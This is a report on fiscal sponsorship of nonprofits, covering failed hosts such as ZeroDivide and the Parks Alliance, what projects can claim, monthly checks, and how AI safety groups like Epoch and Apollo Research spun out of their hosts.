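In 2026 the Federation was still planning a relief fund and could not say when the money would arrive. Its advisers wanted to pay each project in proportion to its loss. About 30 former projects objected that groups whose balances survived had also suffered, losing staff and months of work during the freeze. The objection is reasonable, but paying those groups too would leave less for the projects whose money is gone. The former projects also disliked a clause in the relief paperwork that would stop them from criticising the Federation. Thaddeus Squire of Social Impact Commons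 warned that local donors would lose interest if the argument went on too long.

### What a project can claim

A donor's restriction normally protects a project's money from the host's other creditors, but only until the host spends it. After that, the project has a claim against an organisation that may have nothing left. The project could argue that the host holds the remaining cash in trust for it, so the cash should not go to other creditors such as the landlord. But if 90 groups make that argument about one shared account, they will probably have to divide the account between them.

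Under Model A, the director or committee that signed the sponsorship agreement has to make the claim. A Model C team can claim in its own name, but any money the host has not yet passed on is just as much at risk.

The Parks Alliance used an "assignment for the benefit of creditors", in which a failing organisation hands its assets to someone who sorts out the claims and pays them. No court runs the process in California. A lawyer told The Potrero View that creditors who file late may lose their right to claim. He also said the city had no right to be paid before the neighbourhood groups, except for unpaid taxes.

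If the host is still operating, a project may be better off suing early. In 2012 a small fund for projects in Kenya won a judgment for $4,952 plus costs against a sponsor called Help Is Here, its chief executive and its founder, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory. Few projects will hire a lawyer over such a sum, but small claims courts are designed for people without lawyers.

For larger losses, the state attorney general is often the most useful ally, because that office supervises charities and can sue their directors. The best-documented case is ZeroDivide, a San Francisco foundation that closed in 2016. It sponsored Renaissance Journalism, which trained and supported reporters. As ZeroDivide's income shrank, it allegedly spent about $606,000 of restricted donations on unrelated salaries and programmes. About $530,000 of that had been donated for Renaissance Journalism, according to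 The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *State Punishes Grant Maker That Misused More Than $600,000* (2022).

ZeroDivide showed signs of trouble before it collapsed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Foundation Collapsed. Its Money Is Gone* (2019) reports that its net assets fell from $9.4 million in 2010 to less than $1.5 million in 2014. A former board chair left in June 2015, partly because she thought the organization should plan an orderly closure while it still could. Its managers and board later circulated a presentation about the risks of "dipping further into restricted funds", according to the state's complaint.

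Three funders complained to the attorney general in 2016. The state sued in April 2022 and settled at once. The California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment* (2022) sets out the terms:

- ZeroDivide and six directors and officers were jointly liable for $326,008, payable to Renaissance Journalism's new fiscal sponsor and restricted to that project.
- They also owed the state $138,525 in penalties, late fees and legal costs.
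- The directors had to dissolve ZeroDivide and pass on anything left to the same project.
- The former chief executive and the former chief financial officer could not run a Californian charity or raise money for one for three years.

The defendants denied the allegations and admitted no fault. The damages came to about 62% of Renaissance Journalism's alleged losses and took six years to obtain. The project survived in the meantime because its funders replaced some of the money, some of its partners accepted less than it had promised them, and its founder paid some expenses himself. A collection agency pursued him for $20,000 in card charges that ZeroDivide should have paid.

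A host's directors' insurance may be worth more to a project than the directors' personal liability. In this case the directors were jointly liable, so the project could in principle have collected the whole $326,008 from any one of them, but the attorney general's spokesman said an insurer would pay both the damages and the other costs. Federal and state law also generally protects unpaid directors unless they commit wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Here the state alleged that the board knew about the spending and failed to stop it, and a board that was merely inattentive might have owed nothing.

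It is hard to tell how common such cases are. A Californian official said that many regulators were now regularly seeing money being diverted at fiscal sponsors (LexBlog, 2022). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Inquirer that financial trouble is much less frequent at sponsors because they usually have strong controls. Both may be right, since regulators mostly deal with hosts whose controls failed.

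### Closing while the money is still there

The Open Collective Foundation, a US host that decided in 2024 to dissolve at the end of the year, gave its projects far more time. According to its notice, the last day for donations was 15 March, and projects had until 30 September to make and carry out a plan for spending their balances. They could either close or continue their work at another charity, and the foundation offered to help with both. It also acknowledged that it still had a duty to protect each project's money and ensure it was used only for charitable purposes.

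The foundation stopped taking donations first, so no new money could be lost in the closure, and it kept paying people while projects looked for new hosts. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers stopped payments in August, before it announced the closure in November, and then gave projects less than two months to leave. It had little choice by then, because a host can close slowly and calmly only if it still has the projects' money.

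A host in difficulty can also recover. Intersection for the Arts, a San Francisco arts organisation with many sponsored projects, had a financial crisis but reportedly kept the projects' money secure. It raised money for its own needs instead, including $40,000 from a family foundation for financial analysis and general support, and $50,000 from a property developer to restart a school programme, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory.

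### What to check before signing and every month

Projects can't audit their host, but several of the problems above would have been visible to someone who asked for a few figures.

| Check | When | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the host's cash and savings with the total restricted to projects | Before signing, then yearly | The International Humanities Center had 29 cents for each restricted dollar at the end of 2009 |
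| Read five years of net assets | Before signing | The Parks Alliance fell from almost $30 million to below zero |
| Ask for the latest audit and tax return | Before signing, then yearly | The International Humanities Center had no outside audit before 2008, and ZeroDivide filed no return for 2015 |
| Ask who covers late public grants, and whether projects may overdraw | Before signing | The Federation used some projects' money to pay for others |
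| Compare the host's statement with the project's own record of income and spending | Monthly | The Federation's balances were old or wrong |
| Note how many days each payment takes | Monthly | The International Humanities Center slowed down seven months before its first letter |
| Ask for the host's total cash and total project balances on the same date | Monthly | The Parks Alliance's leaders knew of a severe shortage a year before it closed |

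The first two checks are free, because Form 990 is public. However, a return describes a year that ended months earlier, and it is only as accurate as the host's books. The Federation's return might have looked healthy while its staff were losing track of who owned what. The evaluators should therefore keep their own ledger, even though they pay a host to do their accounts. If their records show $250,000 and the host's statement shows $231,000, they should ask the host to explain the $19,000 difference that week.

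A slow payment may have an innocent cause, such as a new accounting system. The Parks Alliance gave that explanation and the city believed it. The evaluators could test such an explanation by asking for the two totals in the last row of the table, because a host with an administrative problem should still be able to show that it has the cash.

The evaluators can also limit how much they might lose. If their donor paid the $500,000 in four quarterly instalments, and they spent each one before the next arrived, the host would never hold more than $125,000 of it. If the host missed a payroll, they could ask the donor to hold back the next instalment until they found another host.

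## When do projects leave their host, and how is it done?

In a spin-out, a project leaves its host and becomes a separate legal entity. Epoch and Apollo Research, two of the best-known AI safety groups that Rethink Priorities has sponsored, left after two to three years. Epoch became a charity and Apollo became a company. Other projects stay with their host, change hosts or close.

### Why projects leave

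Growth makes a percentage fee harder to justify. Epoch started in April 2022 and had 13 people (nine full-time equivalents) in its first year. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million, 70% more than the year before, according to Epoch AI (2026). A 14% fee on that spending would be $700,000. Epoch could probably have negotiated a lower rate, but even 7% would be $350,000, which is past the break-even point for most teams.

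Epoch AI says that independence gave it its own board, which has four members including the director, Jaime Sevilla. Its account of leaving does not mention the fee. A project's own board can give it more attention than a shared board can, and can also make firmer promises. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) refuses money from for-profit organisations to protect its intellectual independence, but it answered to Rethink Priorities' board when it published that policy. A host's board could in principle overrule such a policy, whereas an independent IAPS could write it into its own bylaws.

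Projects also differ in how much risk and publicity they want, as those at Effective Ventures did. GovAI and Longview Philanthropy, for example, had little reason to share responsibility for each other's mistakes.

The need for investors is a stronger reason to leave, because a charity has no shares to sell. Apollo Research (2026) reported quickly growing demand for its evaluations and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that can pay profits to shareholders but whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, which will pay for products that monitor AI agents.

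A project does not need to become a company just to earn commercial income. Epoch AI, a 501(c)(3) charity, carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025 for clients that included Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and puts any profit back into its mission. Epoch sells research and advice, whereas Apollo wanted money in advance to build a product.

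Sometimes an outside programme's entry rules force a project to choose a particular legal form. Luthien, the AI control group that took part in Catalyze Impact's pilot, was a nonprofit waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status when it joined a Seldon Lab programme that ran from January to April 2026. The programme accepts only for-profit companies, and Luthien also thought grants moved too slowly for the market it hoped to influence, so it formed a Delaware public benefit corporation.

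Other departures follow the host's plans. SparkWell gives projects at most 24 months. METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, described its exit from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as the end of an "incubation period". Projects also have to leave when their host closes.

### Staying, moving or stopping

A spin-out has a one-off cost, which a project recovers only if it lasts long enough. If leaving costs $100,000 in legal fees and staff time, and independence then saves $30,000 a year, the project would need more than three years to recover the cost. A team that expects to finish its work in two years should stay, even if its revenue is above the break-even point. A team should also stay if its leader would have to give up research to manage the accounts.

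Moving to another host avoids the wait for tax exemption, since the new host already has it. Truthful AI, for example, moved to Rethink Priorities from another fiscal sponsor. Its director, Owain Evans, told Rethink Priorities that the group would otherwise have spent considerable time on "complex setup processes" or on looking for another sponsor, which it might not have found. The move also let him keep his visa. The host chose and published this testimonial, but the visa is a specific benefit that a new charity might not have been able to provide in time.

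Closing can be the best choice when a project has answered its question or cannot raise more money. The host pays the last bills, asks each funder what to do with any unspent money, and keeps the records. A good time to decide is while there is still enough money to pay final salaries. If founders set up a new charity mainly to avoid admitting that the work is over, they will have to close it later, at greater expense.

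The host's advice about leaving may not be neutral. Rethink Priorities forecast that its sponsored projects would spend about $7.7 million in 2025, and its own costs for supporting them were $650,000, or 8.4% of that. If a project that spent $2 million left and the support costs stayed the same, those costs would equal 11.4% of the remaining projects' spending. The host would have to cut staff, find new projects or accept a smaller margin. Departures also create work for the host. Rethink Priorities said in late 2025 that preparing IAPS to leave, along with changing US compliance rules, had put extra demands on its operations.

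### How a project leaves

Suppose the four evaluators joined a Model A host three years ago. The team now has 15 people and spends $2.5 million a year, and the host holds $900,000 of the team's grants. The team wants to become a US charity.

A departing project first chooses a legal structure, because this is hard to change later. A single US charity is the simplest option, even for a project with staff in London and Toronto, whom it could employ through an employer of record. A second charity in the UK would let British donors claim tax relief, but it would need its own board and accounts. Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures thought that having two boards and two chief executives made friction more likely, especially in a crisis. The team then incorporates and recruits directors. Most of them should come from outside the staff, since the board will set the leader's salary and may have to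 dismiss them.

Next, the new corporation applies to the IRS for tax exemption. Time with a host does not reduce the $600 fee or shorten the likely wait of up to 191 days. In a recent example from another field, the IPSE Association, an education group in North Carolina, incorporated on 16 June 2025 and received its exemption 177 days later, on 10 December, according to its *Together We Delivered, Together We Grow*. An exemption normally takes effect from the date of incorporation if the organisation applies within 27 months of that date.

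The evaluators can wait more comfortably than most applicants because their host can keep paying them until the IRS replies. If they want to start earlier, the host can switch to Model C and make grants to the new corporation while its application is pending.

During the wait, the team opens a bank account, buys insurance, chooses a health plan and registers for payroll taxes in every state where it has staff. A transfer on 1 January would suit many teams, because each employee would then have only one employer in the tax year.

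The funders also have to agree before the team can take the $900,000 with it, because their grant agreements are with the host. Each funder can consent to a transfer, pay any later instalments directly to the new charity, or ask the host to finish the work under the old agreement. Raising the subject early helps. Apollo had told foundations since 2023 that it might become a company, so they made their grants knowing this could happen. A funder that learned of such a plan only after paying might feel that it had subsidised somebody else's investment.

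The host and the new charity then sign a transfer agreement, which lists what moves, on what date, and who pays for problems that appear later. If the host still has to pay $40,000 of invoices and $60,000 for unused holiday out of the $900,000 in its books, and keeps back $30,000 for late bills, it transfers $770,000. The agreement should give a date for releasing what is left of the $30,000. It should also make clear whether the host has already taken its fee on the balance, because a 7% fee on $770,000 would reduce the transfer by another $53,900.

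### Why the assets normally go to another charity

Under Model A, the host owns the project's assets. Donors deducted their gifts because the assets would serve charitable purposes, so the host cannot give them to the founders as a reward for their work. It can transfer them free of charge to another public charity with a suitable purpose.

A company has to pay the nonprofit a fair price for the intellectual property it takes. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property it wanted, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value, which it did not announce. This kind of property is hard to value because a set of tests for deceptive AI has no obvious market price and may be obsolete in a year. Since the buyer hired the valuer, a careful host would also check the method or get a second opinion.

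Founders can face large penalties for buying a project's assets from its host for less than they are worth. Suppose a host sold software worth $400,000 to the project's founders for $100,000. If the IRS decided that the founders had substantial influence over the host, they could owe a 25% tax on the $300,000 difference, or $75,000. They would also have to return the $300,000 benefit or face a much higher tax.

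Apollo also could not use the charity's leftover money for its products. In January 2026 it had not settled what would happen to the nonprofit entity, but it planned to spend the remaining funds on the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting the science of scheming and the wider field of evaluations. The company also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. He can object to a decision, but the other two directors can outvote him. A funder that wants a stronger guarantee would have to look at the company's charter and other governance rules, which Apollo was still developing.

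### Staff, visas and old liabilities

In the United States, staff usually leave the host and sign new contracts with the new employer. They may lose seniority or have to start a new health insurance deductible unless the team arranges otherwise. British employees have more protection. When an organisation takes over an existing activity, the staff who work on it normally transfer automatically on the same terms under the TUPE rules, along with some old employment liabilities.

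Visas can delay the transfer. For an H-1B, the common US visa for skilled workers, a new employer generally has to file its own petition before the researcher starts work. Nonprofit research organisations can often file outside the annual quota, but companies usually cannot, so a researcher who got a visa through a research charity might have to enter the lottery if the project became a company. In Britain, the new employer needs its own sponsor licence. A project with even one sponsored researcher should speak to an immigration lawyer before it sets a transfer date.

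The evaluators also need the host to transfer copyright in their code and the project's name, website address and private test questions. AI developers gave the host early access to their models under confidentiality agreements, so each developer may have to approve the new charity. If participants gave personal data, the team must check that the consent forms and privacy law allow the host to pass it on.

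Some liabilities remain with the host whatever the two organisations agree. Suppose the host dismissed a researcher in March, the project left in July, and she alleges discrimination in November. She can still sue the host because it was her employer. The new charity may have promised to reimburse the host, but that promise does not bind the researcher, and she may try to sue both. Employment claims insurance often covers only claims made while the policy is in force. The host should keep its policy or buy an extension for late claims, and the two sides should agree who pays for it.

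Other models make leaving easier. A Model C project already has its own entity, staff and contracts, so it mainly needs its own tax exemption and a new way to receive grants. A Model L host can transfer the whole company to another charity, so most contracts stay with the same party.

The next table gives rough estimates for a Model A project that becomes a US charity. Only the IRS figure and the notice period come from published sources.

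| Step | Likely time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a structure, incorporate and appoint a board | 1 to 3 months | Immediately |
| Wait for the IRS | About 6 months, sometimes longer | After incorporation |
| Set up banking, payroll and insurance | 1 to 3 months | After incorporation |
| Get funders' consent and negotiate the transfer | 2 to 4 months | During the IRS's review |
| Transfer visas | Weeks to several months | Once the new employer is ready |
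| Give notice to the host | 60 days under the Social Impact Commons template | When the new charity is nearly ready |
| Settle the final accounts | 1 to 3 months | After the transfer |

Because many steps overlap, a project can realistically expect to take nine to twelve months from deciding to leave to running its first independent payroll. A project that becomes a company doesn't have to wait for the IRS, but it must put a value on its property and may have to negotiate with investors.

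### The spin-outs compared

The table covers six AI safety groups and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and an events campus in Berkeley.

| Project and former or current host | Time with the host | Departure | Size | Legal form afterwards | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), Rethink Priorities | About a year | By early 2024 | Unclear | Nonprofit | Unclear |
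| METR, ARC | Unclear | Announced September and December 2023 | Unclear | Nonprofit | End of incubation |
| Epoch, Rethink Priorities | 2022 to early 2025 | Early 2025 | Spent about $2.9 million in 2024 | 501(c)(3) charity | Own board, given as a result of leaving |
| Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI | Unclear | Announced May 2025 | Unclear | Nonprofit | Unclear |
| Apollo Research, Rethink Priorities | About two and a half years | Announced January 2026 | Unclear; began with eight researchers and engineers | PBC | Demand, scale and investment |
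| Lightcone Infrastructure, Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Several years | By its 2026 fundraiser | Spent $10.5 million in one earlier year | 501(c)(3) charity | Unclear |
| IAPS, Rethink Priorities | Since its launch | Planned for 2026 | Unclear | Separate entity | Unclear |

ERA, which runs research fellowships in Cambridge, had already spun off from a student initiative when it joined Rethink Priorities, according to ERA's launch announcement. Rethink Priorities' tax return for 2023, reproduced by Impala, lists ERA alongside Epoch and Apollo. By early 2024, Rethink Priorities was describing ERA as an independent nonprofit. ERA has grown since, and in December 2026 it listed 16 research managers and 11 other programme staff.

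Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) puts the organisation's start in about June 2023, and Rethink Priorities sponsored it from the beginning. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), by contrast, began inside its host. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced it as the host's own launch, so its staff had never had a separate organisation. In April 2026 IAPS still named Rethink Priorities as its sponsor, and it is unclear whether the separation has since taken place.

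Judging by its public announcements, METR left its host quickly. Then called ARC Evals, it announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC. On 4 December, 76 days later, it announced its new name and said it was becoming a standalone nonprofit. The legal work could have started before the first announcement and continued after the second.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, hosted the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) describes the Forum's successful move from sponsored project to independent nonprofit.

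A project can gain considerable independence before it leaves its host. Lightcone had its own managers while it was still legally part of CFAR, a charity that teaches reasoning skills. In one year under that arrangement, Lightcone spent $6.25 million of its $10.5 million on renovating its campus, which raised the property's value by about $3.2 million. The property had a mortgage, and transferring a mortgaged building normally requires the lender's agreement as well as the host's. Lightcone Infrastructure now raises money as a 501(c)(3) charity with its own taxpayer number.

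Six of these seven left successfully or say they did, but we probably can't infer much from them about the average hosted project. Groups have good reason to announce a new board or investor, while those that run out of money may just stop updating their websites. Rethink Priorities had supported 15 projects by the end of 2025, eight of them sponsored that year. Of the roughly seven earlier projects, only ERA and Epoch are in the table. Some of the others were short events that had no reason to become organisations, but any project that failed to raise money would also be missing.

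The reasons projects give for leaving are also selective. A founder who left because payments were slow or the host was difficult would rarely publish that, especially while the host still had to transfer the money.

The cases also cannot show that independence causes growth. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given Epoch about $13.2 million by the time Epoch left its host. From March 2025 to October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave another $34.6 million, including a single grant of $22.7 million. But interest in AI also grew greatly over that period, and Epoch had already raised a $6.9 million grant in 2023 while Rethink Priorities was its sponsor, so having a host evidently did not deter its largest funder.

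### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Those projects left one at a time, most of them apparently by choice. But in late 2023, Effective Ventures decided that all its projects had to leave.

Effective Ventures announced the plan in December 2023 together with its FTX settlements, and said it could begin because it considered the dispute resolved. Settling first was sensible, because if the charities had moved large sums to new organisations while FTX's estate still had a claim, the estate might have accused them of putting money out of its reach.

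According to the announcement, the whole process was expected to take one to two years, and the details were expected to differ between projects. The table lists the outcomes and their dates, using the latest possible date where the exact one is unclear.

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Independent by April 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Independent by April 2025 |
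| Giving What We Can | Left in the year to June 2025 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds | Agreed to merge and leave together, but missed their target of 1 July 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | Included in the plan to leave; exact date unclear |
| Wytham Abbey | Closed, after which the charity sold the house for less than £6 million |

Even CEA's target date was about 19 months after the decision, much longer than the nine to twelve months a simpler project would need. CEA had staff and donors in two countries and was taking on a grantmaker at the same time. Zach Robinson was chief executive of both CEA and EV US, so he would have been on both sides of any negotiation between them. He planned to disclose such conflicts and withdraw from decisions where appropriate, so other people had to learn the details.

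The best evidence of what leaving costs is Open Philanthropy's $460,000 grant to EV UK for CEA's move. That figure is a poor guide to the costs a small team would face, because CEA was one of the largest projects and needed arrangements in both countries. It is unclear how much the other projects spent, but they saved some work by adapting Effective Ventures' policies on conflicts of interest, harassment and donor checks instead of writing their own.

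A break-up also gets harder for the host as projects leave. Effective Ventures still needed accountants, lawyers and trustees for the last projects, but it could not offer new staff job security. It searched for someone to replace Robinson at EV US and found nobody with the right experience. The remaining projects therefore depended on a shrinking organisation whose best employees had good reason to look for other work. A project in the same position should ask the host which staff have agreed to stay until the final transfer, and who will answer questions about its old payroll and tax records after those staff leave.
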